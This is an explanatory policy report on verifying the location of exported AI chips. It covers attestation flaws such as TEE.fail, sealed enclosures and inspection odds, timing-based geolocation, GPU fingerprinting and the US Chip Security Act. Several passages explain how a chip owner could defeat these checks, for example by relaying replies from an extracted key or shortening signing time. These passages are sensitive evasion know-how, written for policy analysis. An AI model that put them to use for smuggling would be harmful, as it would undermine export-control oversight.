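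When a flaw affects a whole generation of processors, the verifier must either refuse them all, including those with honest owners, or accept reports that may be false. Manufacturers have been slow to refuse flawed processors. According to Unmitigated Risk, vulnerable platforms kept their trusted status for months after researchers disclosed flaws in SGX in 2022.

Firmware updates fix many software flaws, and attestation helps enforce those updates. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a flaw, reported in 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports without physical access. AMD began releasing fixes in late November 2025, and its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists the minimum version a verifier should require for each processor series, which lets the verifier reject unpatched machines.

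For this to work, a machine running old firmware must not be able to pass as one running new firmware. AMD therefore makes the signing key depend on the firmware version, so that a key taken from old firmware cannot sign for a later release. But the keys for all versions come from the root seed. Anyone who has recovered that seed from a particular Milan processor can meet any minimum version the verifier sets, so updates no longer help with that processor.

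Updates don't help against TEE.fail either. The Ritual engineer says the weakness lasts for the lifetime of the hardware, because new firmware cannot change how these processors encrypt memory. Replacing the hardware would remove a weakness only if the new model was designed to resist the same attack. AMD's *SNPeek* points customers worried about side channels to new features in the company's Zen 5 processors, including Ciphertext Hiding. The TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also works on AMD systems with Ciphertext Hiding.

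Intel has proposed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. If the operator suspects a theft, it can reset the processor to create a new identifier. A verifier that requires a current endorsement will then reject forgeries that use the old identifier. The scheme is optional, and the Ritual engineer wrote in 2026 that the tools for it had not yet shipped. It suits a cloud company that wants to reassure customers. In export control, however, the operator is the party under suspicion, so its endorsement adds little unless an independent inspector also signs it.

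### Matching the security to the adversary

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of owner and argues that no single standard of security fits them all. Commercial companies want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties, and mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and licence checks. Signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot can largely address these weaknesses. Well-resourced groups outside government can also attack selected chips physically with equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and study or alter its circuits.

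Ansari aims to make cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups. For states, the aim is only that cheating leave evidence inspectors can find. Ansari argues that even a rich state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one at a time, and considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture the greater danger because it would affect an entire production run.

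TEE.fail weakens the distinction between companies and better-equipped attackers. Keysight observes that it made sense to exclude physical attacks when they required million-dollar equipment, but graduate students can now build what they need on a small budget. A neocloud can afford the $1,000 this takes, a tiny fraction of the price of one AI server. Where a verifier relies on the main processor's key, cheating is already far cheaper than giving up a forbidden sale.

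TEE.fail also weakens the claim that physical attacks don't scale. The Ritual engineer says the attack takes about 15 minutes. At that rate, if each server holds eight GPUs, one technician could attack all 125 servers in a fleet of 1,000 GPUs in about 31 hours, not counting the time to shut them down and restart them. Ansari's point holds for attacks that require a laboratory to dismantle each chip, but not for every physical attack. Software attacks such as the one on Milan may be even easier to repeat.

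The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the processors they sell, but calls this speculation. If they do keep them, a government with legal power over the manufacturer could demand a key instead of attacking the chip.

### Sealed enclosures and random inspection

An enclosure around the chip or the whole server would make physical access harder. Sensors inside could erase the keys or permanently disable the chip when someone breaks in, as in the proposed guarantee processor. Ansari prefers one well-defended enclosure to many small security circuits spread across a chip, because designers can concentrate their effort on a single barrier. But one successful method of entry defeats everything inside. Designers might also identify a chip by tiny physical differences from manufacturing, leaving no stored key to steal, though Ansari notes that the security of this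 method needs more research.

Tamper-evident seals depend on inspectors, who can choose servers at random so that the owner cannot prepare only the ones they will see. If a share *f* of the servers has been opened, an inspector examines *n* of them, and he recognises tampering with probability *d* on each opened server he examines, then his chance of finding at least one is approximately

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *d* × *f*)^*n*

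Suppose an owner has tampered with 5% of a large fleet and the inspector examines 60 servers. If the inspector recognises every broken seal, he has a 95% chance of catching the owner. If he recognises only one in five, the chance falls to about 45%. If the owner has tampered with only 0.5% of the servers, the chance is about one in four even when the inspector recognises every broken seal.

The formula covers only interference that disturbs the seal. Neither a software attack nor a backdoor added at the factory requires anyone to open the case. To look for altered circuits, inspectors would have to cut open a sample of chips and compare them with the approved design, which destroys the chips and requires the manufacturer's help.

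### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Ansari models tamper evidence on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The agency needs a good chance of discovering that someone opened a container, not a container that no state can open, because a state that fears discovery may decide not to try. If the same approach were applied to chips, engineers would not have to build hardware that a national laboratory cannot defeat.

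The argument works best for counting chips. To move a militarily useful number, a state would have to tamper with many seals, and each act of tampering adds to the risk of discovery. The chips would also stay useful for years, so a discovery six months later could still lead to their return or to a halt in further sales.

Detecting a breach after the fact is a much weaker safeguard for model weights than for uranium. A state that diverts uranium still has to build a weapon, which gives inspectors some time. A thief can run a stolen model as soon as it is copied, and may need to open only one server to get it. A developer who wants to keep weights secret from a hostile state needs hardware that prevents the theft, or must keep the weights out of that state's reach.

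Besides using seals, the IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material, sends inspectors, runs remote cameras, takes environmental samples and uses satellite images. Some of these methods have equivalents for AI, such as chip registries and measurements of a data centre's power use or heat. Power readings can reveal a large undeclared facility, but they cannot show whether a declared server has a stolen key.

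Inspected states have also accepted the IAEA's presence, whereas a neocloud that buys GPUs has accepted only the terms of sale. Those terms could include seals and a duty to explain every broken one. Without these requirements, an inspector who finds that someone has opened a server learns little, because technicians routinely open servers to replace failed parts.

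## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

A chip produces the same attestation in Shenzhen as in Singapore, but its reply takes longer to reach a server in Singapore when the chip is in Shenzhen. Delay-based location verification uses that difference. A landmark server, a trusted server at a known location, times the chip's signed reply and calculates the chip's maximum possible distance. Nvidia's reported use of network delays in Fleet Intelligence relies on the same principle.

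Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), explains why it suits AI chips poorly. A receiver needs a clear view of the sky, which a rack in a data centre doesn't have. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and researchers faked them in one demonstration for about $200. Timing a chip's replies is much less precise, but even an owner who controls everything else in the building can't make a signal travel faster than light.

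### From a timed reply to a distance

The landmark starts a clock and sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, as in any attestation. When the signed reply arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks the signature. The elapsed time is the round-trip time, or RTT. The chip spends part of it computing the signature, and the signal spends the rest travelling out and back. The chip's distance *d* from the landmark therefore has an upper limit:

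*d* ≤ *v* × (RTT − *t*) / 2

Here *v* is the speed of the signal and *t* is the shortest time the chip could take to produce its reply. The verifier has to choose both values, and a wrong choice can help a smuggler.

A distance limit calculated with *v* set to the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, holds for any network the owner might build, because no signal can travel faster. Most internet traffic uses optical fibre, where light travels at about 200 km per millisecond. If a verifier used that speed and the owner sent his replies by radio or satellite, where signals travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the verifier would underestimate the distance by up to a third.

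The same caution applies to *t*. If a verifier subtracts 30 ms for signing but the owner has found a way to make the chip sign in 5 ms, the 25 ms saved lets the owner move the chip 3,750 km farther away without changing the total delay. A cautious verifier subtracts only the minimum signing time established by tests, and sets *t* to zero if no such tests exist. The chip may then seem farther away than it is, which can cause a false alarm but cannot hide a smuggled chip.

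### A chip declared in Johor

Suppose a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip whose owner has declared it in Johor, the Malaysian state just across the strait, and the reply arrives after 10 ms. With *v* at 300 and *t* at zero, the chip is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away. It therefore cannot be in Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is roughly 2,000 km from Singapore, or in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km away. Any reply faster than about 13 ms would rule out Hainan, and one faster than about 17 ms would rule out Hong Kong.

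If the reply instead takes 35 ms because the chip signs slowly, the limit becomes 5,250 km, a radius that includes Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing. Even if the chip is in Johor as declared, the measurement can't rule out any of those cities.

Engineers can try to keep the slow work out of the timed part. An anonymous design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes that the chip and the landmark set up an encrypted connection using the chip's certificate before they start timing short messages. Most GPUs cannot run that exchange themselves, so the server's main processor handles it for them. The landmark might therefore be timing the main processor while the GPU is somewhere else. To prevent this, the note requires the GPU to sign messages that the main processor can relay but cannot produce itself. The measured delay then includes some signing time, so a GPU that signs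 quickly is easier to locate.

Neither reply shows whether the chip is in Johor or Singapore, which are about 25 km apart. To rule out locations more than 25 km away, the landmark would need a reply within 0.17 ms. IAPS therefore separates locating a chip in general, which it considers unsolved in several respects, from showing that a chip is outside a restricted country. It thinks manufacturers should probably add the ability to show the latter as soon as possible. Even this is hard near a border. Gdańsk in Poland is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad in Russia, so a landmark in Gdańsk would need a reply in under 0.7 ms to rule Kaliningrad out.

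### Several landmarks on a real network

Each timed reply puts the chip inside a circle around one landmark, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. If the Johor chip replies to a landmark in Singapore in 15 ms, it is within 2,250 km of Singapore, a circle that includes Hainan. If it also replies to a landmark in Jakarta in 16 ms, it is within 2,400 km of Jakarta. Hainan is about 2,700 km from Jakarta, so the overlap excludes it.

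Real connections are slower than the formula's ideal. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that passed through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. It covered 11,050 km to reach a point 7,500 km away. A round trip on that route would take at least 110 ms in fibre. For that delay, the vacuum formula would give a maximum distance of about 16,600 km, a radius that covers most of the Earth.

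Congestion also adds delay, so the design note has each landmark send about 20 messages and keep only the fastest reply. This removes temporary delays but not the delay from an indirect route. After some experiments with real ping times, IAPS expected that checks assuming signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail to confirm correctly reported chip locations, perhaps in more than half of cases.

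Calibration gives tighter results. Landmarks time messages to one another over known distances, and their measurements give a curve of how far a signal usually travels in a given time. The curve in the design note lies above about 95% of the observed distances, so it describes ordinary traffic rather than a physical limit. An owner who leases dark fibre (spare cable that carries no one else's traffic) could send replies faster than the curve predicts and make the chip seem nearer than it is. A verifier who relies on calibration therefore gives up some certainty in return for fewer false alarms.

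When reply delays give only a rough location, comparing a chip's current delay with its past delays can help. If a chip has answered in 12 ms for a year and suddenly takes 40 ms, IAPS suggests that someone may have moved it. A new internet provider could also cause the longer delay, so a regulator should ask about the change before accusing anyone.

A buyer may not want the operator of a foreign landmark to learn where the buyer's chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for security processors attached to AI chips, has the device rather than the landmark time their exchanges. The device potentially does this without identifying itself, and reports only that it is in an allowed area. The verifier has to trust the device to do the calculation correctly.

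### What an owner can do to the timing

An owner can easily delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther from the landmark. This doesn't help a smuggler who wants a chip in Shenzhen to appear to be in Johor, because he would need a faster reply and the signal cannot travel faster than light. Using a virtual private network to disguise the connection usually adds delay too, because the traffic takes a detour.

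A smuggler can avoid a clear answer by adding delay. A fast reply can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow reply is no evidence that the chip is outside a forbidden region, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out. The scheme in the design note would flag a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, and a regulator would still need other evidence that the chip had moved.

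These limits on cheating hold only if the chip signs its replies. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) reports that attackers can make ordinary pings, the standard messages for testing a connection, appear to return faster than they did. By also adding delay, they can fake a position to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place. Answering an ordinary ping requires no secret, so a machine near the landmark can answer for one far away. Requiring a signed reply to an unpredictable number prevents this, because nobody can produce the reply until the number has reached the key.

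A landmark's operator could also cheat, for example by reporting a 1 ms reply from a chip on another continent. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), by Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, describes a method that still works when a large fraction of the participants are dishonest. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the method uses trigonometry to estimate, for each landmark, how far the chip could be from its declared position in every direction. A false report then conflicts with the honest ones, provided enough landmarks are honest.

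### Trials and costs

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) write in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a rudimentary version of the method has already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. They don't describe its design or report its accuracy, so the trial is evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, but it doesn't show that anyone could reliably find a smuggled chip this way.

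The published accuracy figures come from studies that located ordinary computers on the internet, not AI chips. The design note cites research that located computers to within 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 nodes, and with similar precision in the United States, using 450 landmarks.

Alpay and Alpay tried the approach on rented GPUs. In one test, they timed connections from a machine in Sofia, Bulgaria, to 30 landmarks. The tightest limit placed the machine within 3,168 km of a landmark. The test rejected nine of eleven false locations but could not rule out Reykjavik, on the far side of Europe.

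RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices, gave much better results. Measurements from 168 devices placed a machine with an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its declared data centre. The nearest device measured a round trip of 0.79 ms, which corresponds to a distance of at most 79 km at the speed of light in fibre, or about 118 km at the more cautious vacuum speed. A 169th device was discarded because it reported an impossibly fast reply from a distant location. A machine with an older V100 was placed only within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest reliable device was farther away.

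These figures show that the number and position of landmarks matter a great deal. The measurements didn't test how the method would perform against a smuggler, because the measuring devices timed replies from an ordinary network port on the host machine instead of signed replies from the GPU. A dishonest host could put a cheap computer behind that port and keep the GPU in another country.

Cost estimates vary, but all are small compared with the value of the chips. In 2024, IAPS estimated that setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years would cost under $1 million. Avellar and Grunewald, who cite the same IAPS work, give under $1 million for the firmware alone, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Three years would cost about $8 million to $38 million. Spread over a million chips, even the highest annual figure is $12.50 per chip.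 The estimates don't include investigating false alarms, which could cost more than the landmark servers if IAPS is right about how often chips in their declared locations would fail the check.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, considers delay measurement and physical inspection the two best ways to verify a chip's location. In a cost-benefit analysis of only these two methods, CSET found delay measurement more cost-effective. It recommends combining delay measurement with a small number of inspections.

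### Inspectors, cameras and recalled chips

An on-site inspection can reveal more than delay measurements from a landmark. In the procedure that Avellar and Grunewald propose, the data centre first submits its licence, its inventory, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspector. The inspector then compares a random sample of serial numbers with the records, checks that the machines run, and photographs them. Travel and staff make inspections expensive, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for risky exports and for chips that have failed another check.

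An inspector also needs a list of the chips that should be at the site. BIS's licence and export filings show how many chips an exporter has shipped over time, but not how many a site holds today. BIS's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, though it does require them from data centres with "validated end user" status.

According to prosecutors, the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's identities as well as hardware.

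Video is cheaper but easier to fake. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, as the IAEA's cameras monitor nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera around while an auditor gives directions. The main worry is that software could replace the live picture with a generated one that shows nothing wrong. The auditor can respond with unpredictable requests, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that fixed cameras sign their own footage and that each be in view of another. The verifier then depends on a root of trust in the camera, which the owner can also physically access.

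In another option the same researchers describe, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. Data centres already swap out faulty parts. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs found that technicians physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year, so a small recall programme would add little to the work. But a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggler who could get a chip through customs might still meet the deadline. Avellar and Grunewald would require an established courier, partly to make it harder to send a chip from an unauthorised place.

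Avellar and Grunewald rate delay measurement, on-site inspection and recalls as highly effective and both kinds of video as moderately effective. Of these methods, they consider only delay measurement non-invasive, and they recommend using it continuously and sending cameras or people when a result looks wrong. They also want other sources of information, because the IAEA once relied mostly on checks at declared sites and missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme.

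### A key outside its chip

A landmark measures the distance to whatever holds the private key. An owner who has extracted the key can therefore leave it in a cheap computer in Johor and send the chip to Shenzhen, and the landmark's measurements will still place the chip in Malaysia. More landmarks don't help, because they would also locate the computer rather than the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose verifying a chip's location without relying on the key.

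The program identifies a GPU by its small manufacturing differences. It instructs many parts of the GPU to increase a shared counter at the same moment and records the order in which they do so. This order varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that sets which parts are used and how long each one waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint.

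Before the chip is sold, someone would run the program with many secret seeds and store the resulting fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send the chip one of those seeds, time the answer and compare it with the stored fingerprint. Each seed would be used only once, to prevent replays.

The researchers tested this on 24 rented H200 GPUs, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every GPU, or 480 runs in all. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they made no mistakes, though with this little data the true accuracy could be as low as 98.5%. If the single-run error rate held in a fleet of 1,000 honest chips, one round of checks would produce about 12 false alarms.

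Timing is a harder problem than accuracy. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, long enough for a signal in a vacuum to travel to the Moon and back, so the verifier can't set *t* to zero. It has to subtract the running time and prove that the owner can't shorten it. An owner who made the program just 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would gain 29 ms and could hide the chip 4,350 km farther away. To keep the error below 500 km, the verifier would need to know the minimum running time to within about 0.1%.

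Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might use a faster version or simulate the chip on other hardware. They suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs in reserve so that the owner can't prepare for all of them. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. It must at least survive transport, because the chip ships to its buyer right after registration. Daily checks for five years would need 1,825 seeds, and running each one eight times during registration would take the factory about 12 hours per chip.

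Alpay and Alpay instead fingerprint a GPU by measuring how long each of its processing units takes to reach different parts of memory. Their program combines the resulting map with the network measurements in a "topology certificate" that a verifier can check without a GPU. One map barely changed during six hours of heavy use. The maps also reveal a GPU's model. A V100 behaves as one block of memory, while a B200 shows two halves with 74 processing units each, because Nvidia builds it from two pieces of silicon.

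The fingerprint would expose an owner who left an older model as a decoy, but it is less clear that it would expose a decoy of the same model. The researchers told two GPUs apart with perfect accuracy, but one was an RTX 5090 with 170 processing units and the other an RTX PRO 6000 with 188, so counting the units would also have distinguished them. They rely on earlier studies by others for the claim that two GPUs of the same model differ enough to be told apart. They also argue that the fingerprint prevents a nearby machine from answering for a distant GPU, which would be true if the timed reply itself contained the fingerprint. In their tests, they measured the fingerprint and the network timing separately and joined the records afterwards with a hash. The hash shows that nobody altered the records, but not that both measurements came from the same place.

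### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a shipping container or warehouse has no power or network connection, so it cannot answer a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method therefore can't detect diversion on the way to the buyer. A chip also cannot answer if its owner has switched off the server or disconnected it from the internet.

Diversion at that stage can be large. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Servers diverted before reaching Malaysia do not reply to a landmark there.

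A registry of exported chips, with a deadline for each chip's first answer, would reveal which chips had not replied. BIS might require every chip to answer from its declared country within 60 days of delivery, and the design note would require owners to report when they resell or retire one. Recalls could cover chips in storage, since owners can mail in a chip without powering it on. A smuggler would still have up to 60 days before anyone started looking, and a missed deadline would show that the chip was missing but not where it had gone.

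## The Chip Security Act: a duty to know where exported chips are

Landmark servers and recall programmes find missing chips only if someone is required to run them. Nvidia's requirement for foreign neoclouds is only company policy, but the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a legal duty. It would make the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, require some way to detect the diversion of advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. As of 4 December 2026, Congress had not passed the bill, but its leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill.

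### Eighteen months in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Senate version on 9 May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Eight House members followed with their own version on 15 May, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga and Illinois Democrat Bill Foster led the group. The original text gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that exported chips be "outfitted with" location verification. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website replaced those words with "secured by". The change matters because an inspector's visit can help secure a chip without any built-in mechanism.

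The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and industry feedback. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the deadlines in the committee's version with those from 2025 and suspects industry pressure lengthened them. Rehman is a blogger with no legal experience, but the deadlines are easy to check.

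On 28 June, Huizenga (2026) offered a further version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, as an addition to the House's defence bill. This version made the reporting duty optional.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce must require a mechanism within | 180 days | one year | one year |
| Rule on reporting suspected diversion | mandatory | mandatory | optional |
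| First study of stronger mechanisms due within | one year | two years | two years |
| Requiring those stronger mechanisms | mandatory | optional | optional |

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but the bill had no comparable chip provisions. Reports from November differ on how far the Senate had got. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* says the Senate's bill already contained the Act, while Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* describes chip restrictions in the Senate as a proposed amendment.

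Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December, removing the last obstacle to an agreement. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the Act to the final defence package, along with the AI Overwatch Act on chip sales to China and the Match Act on chipmaking equipment. Her sources said the bills had changed little, so the June text is probably a good guide to the final one, though details may differ. Leaders had not yet released the package, and both chambers still had to vote on it.

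Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. President Trump had not endorsed the chip measures, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military spending. An agreement among lawmakers can still collapse at this stage. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, backed by the White House, that got a different chip-export bill removed from the same annual package.

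### Three accepted ways to check

Under the June text, an exported chip must be "secured by a chip security mechanism that enables reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern". That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds. The mechanism therefore doesn't have to detect a chip's move from Malaysia to Thailand, even if the move breaches its export licence. This duty is easier to meet than a duty to locate each chip.

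The Act lists three kinds of mechanism and lets Commerce approve others. The first is a periodic on-site audit or inventory where the buyer said the chips would be. The second uses secure software or firmware to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted landmark server. The third is a periodic statement by an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all the chips.

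The Act calls these company statements "attestations", but they are unrelated to the signed reports that a chip produces. An American company that relies on them must also certify that it continuously controls, operates, repairs and disposes of the chips. A large American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia could probably certify this, but a chipmaker that sells servers outright to a Malaysian neocloud could not, because it gives up control at the sale. The condition mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a reliable foreign company would have to prove.

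Commerce chooses among these options and can set different requirements for different regions or companies. For instance, it could accept written statements from an American cloud company in Norway but demand timed replies from a reseller in Malaysia. The Act's effect will depend heavily on these choices. If Commerce accepted written statements almost everywhere, the Act would add little to the assurances buyers already give.

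Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic". An operator who knows the date of a visit can move hardware into or out of the data centre beforehand, which is why nuclear inspectors also make random or short-notice visits. The wording allows Commerce to require unannounced audits but doesn't oblige it to.

### Deadlines, reports and records

If the Act became law on 20 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by mid-July 2027 on the mechanisms it planned to require, propose rules by mid-September, and issue final rules by 20 December 2027. The duty covers only techniques that Commerce recommends and that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. Read literally, the second limit excludes any technique that first becomes practical during the year of rule-writing.

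Commerce would then study stronger mechanisms by December 2028 and could require them up to two years after that. As part of the study, Commerce must estimate the cost of defeating each method on a large scale. That cost may be low for some methods, since researchers have already extracted attestation keys cheaply.

The reporting rule also changed. In the 2025 version, a licence holder had to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, so an exporter that never looked would rarely have anything to report. In the later versions, a report is due when the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, once the owner has had a reasonable time to check or repair it. Signs of tampering, including attempts to disable or fake the mechanism, also trigger a report. A chip that stops responding would therefore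 need an explanation. But the June text provides only that the final rule "may" contain this duty.

Commerce may also keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and may require anyone involved in designing, selling, securing or distributing the chips to supply the information it needs. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory. Without it, BIS would have to rely on exporters' own lists to know which chips should be responding to location checks.

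The duty to have a mechanism begins when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. A chip already in a foreign data centre does not need one unless it changes hands or crosses another border. Commerce could still use its powers to verify where that chip is. The Act covers chips designed or marketed for AI data centres, and places the duty on the companies that design them, such as Nvidia, rather than on the factories that make them.

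### Kill switches, geofencing and waivers

Under a clause in the June text, Commerce need not require a kill switch, geofencing (which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area), or anything else that hinders a chip's functions or meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. It also need not require location checks that depend on physical changes to the hardware.

This clause means that nobody can read the Act as an order to build kill switches. Supporters often present it as a ban, but it doesn't forbid Commerce from using its other powers under export law to require them. A buyer who wants a firm assurance would need a clause that forbids kill switches outright.

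Commerce could also waive any of the Act's requirements, but only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing export powers can't deal with competing foreign chips. It would then have to send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days in advance. These conditions are hard to meet together, so waivers are unlikely to become routine.

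Buyers might get looser export controls in return. Commerce must consider recommending them for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, but it doesn't have to recommend any.

### The smuggling cases

A week before the committee vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro over the alleged diversion, which they valued at $2.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The defendants allegedly used hair dryers to move labels onto the dummy servers, according to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

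If the allegations are true, they count against two of the Act's three options. The dummy servers would have been there to deceive an on-site audit. And since Super Micro is an American company, an American company's signature would not be enough reason to accept a statement.

The editorial also mentions a 25 March case in which the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million to China. That would be about $283,000 per chip, so the 600 items were probably whole servers.

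The Act gained most of its momentum from an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. NBC News, as cited by the news site Infobae, reported that Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged smuggling to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports about his relationship with Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and returned eleven days later. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed later that month over smuggling concerns. The company denies wrongdoing and says its founder left in August 2025.

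In late November, Bloomberg traced an Nvidia GB300 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, to a data centre in Shanghai. The US government has never authorised exports of Blackwell chips to China. According to Thomas's *Jensen Huang Said Nvidia's Blackwell Racks Were Too Big to Smuggle*, a company working at the data centre had pledged the rack as collateral for a $14 million loan. Reporters found the rack's serial number in Chinese regulatory filings and entered it into a public warranty database. The company that pledged the rack provides services to Megaspeed, but Bloomberg could not establish how the rack reached China or whether Megaspeed had diverted it.

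There is good evidence that restricted chips reached Shanghai, but nobody has publicly shown who sent them. Reporters made the discovery without new technology, by matching a serial number with a record. BIS could do this much more often if it kept the register that the Act would allow but not require.

The total amount of smuggling is disputed. AI Frontiers puts it at tens of thousands of chips a year. In October 2026, Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Jensen Huang has gone further and said there is no evidence of diversion, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the Shanghai rack. Nvidia's milder claim covers only known diversion, and without regular checks some diversion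 will go undetected.

### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

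Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately given him a different answer, and that when he discussed the technical questions with its representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm the account. The account therefore rests on the word of Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, though Nvidia's later decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds supports it.

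The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop". It also argues that the trade groups' demand that companies validate the technology worldwide before the law takes effect is circular, because companies have little reason to deploy it worldwide until a law requires them to.

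Supporters can also point to Google, which already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters in 2025. But Google owns both the chips and the buildings, so it has no reason to evade its own checks. No published trial has tested location checks on a large fleet whose owner was trying to cheat. The association is right that the method is untested under those conditions, but Foster has the better case that Nvidia can build it. The Act can work without this method, since Commerce may require inspections instead.

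### New security holes and lost sales

Nvidia wrote in August 2025 that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The same article reported that some policy experts worried that location tracking would raise privacy concerns among customers and could lead to more intrusive controls. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the Act could create new vulnerabilities and thinks it very possible that lawmakers will later require kill switches. It cites 2024 proposals from research institutes for chips that need regular licence renewals or can communicate with only certain other chips.

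Transformer answers that timing a chip's replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The Action Fund adds that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so a location check would need little new software. Both replies are persuasive about secret access, but any added program could still contain a flaw, and someone could still steal a database listing the location and user of every advanced American chip abroad. Under the June text, Commerce must prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks only when it develops the stronger mechanisms of later years.

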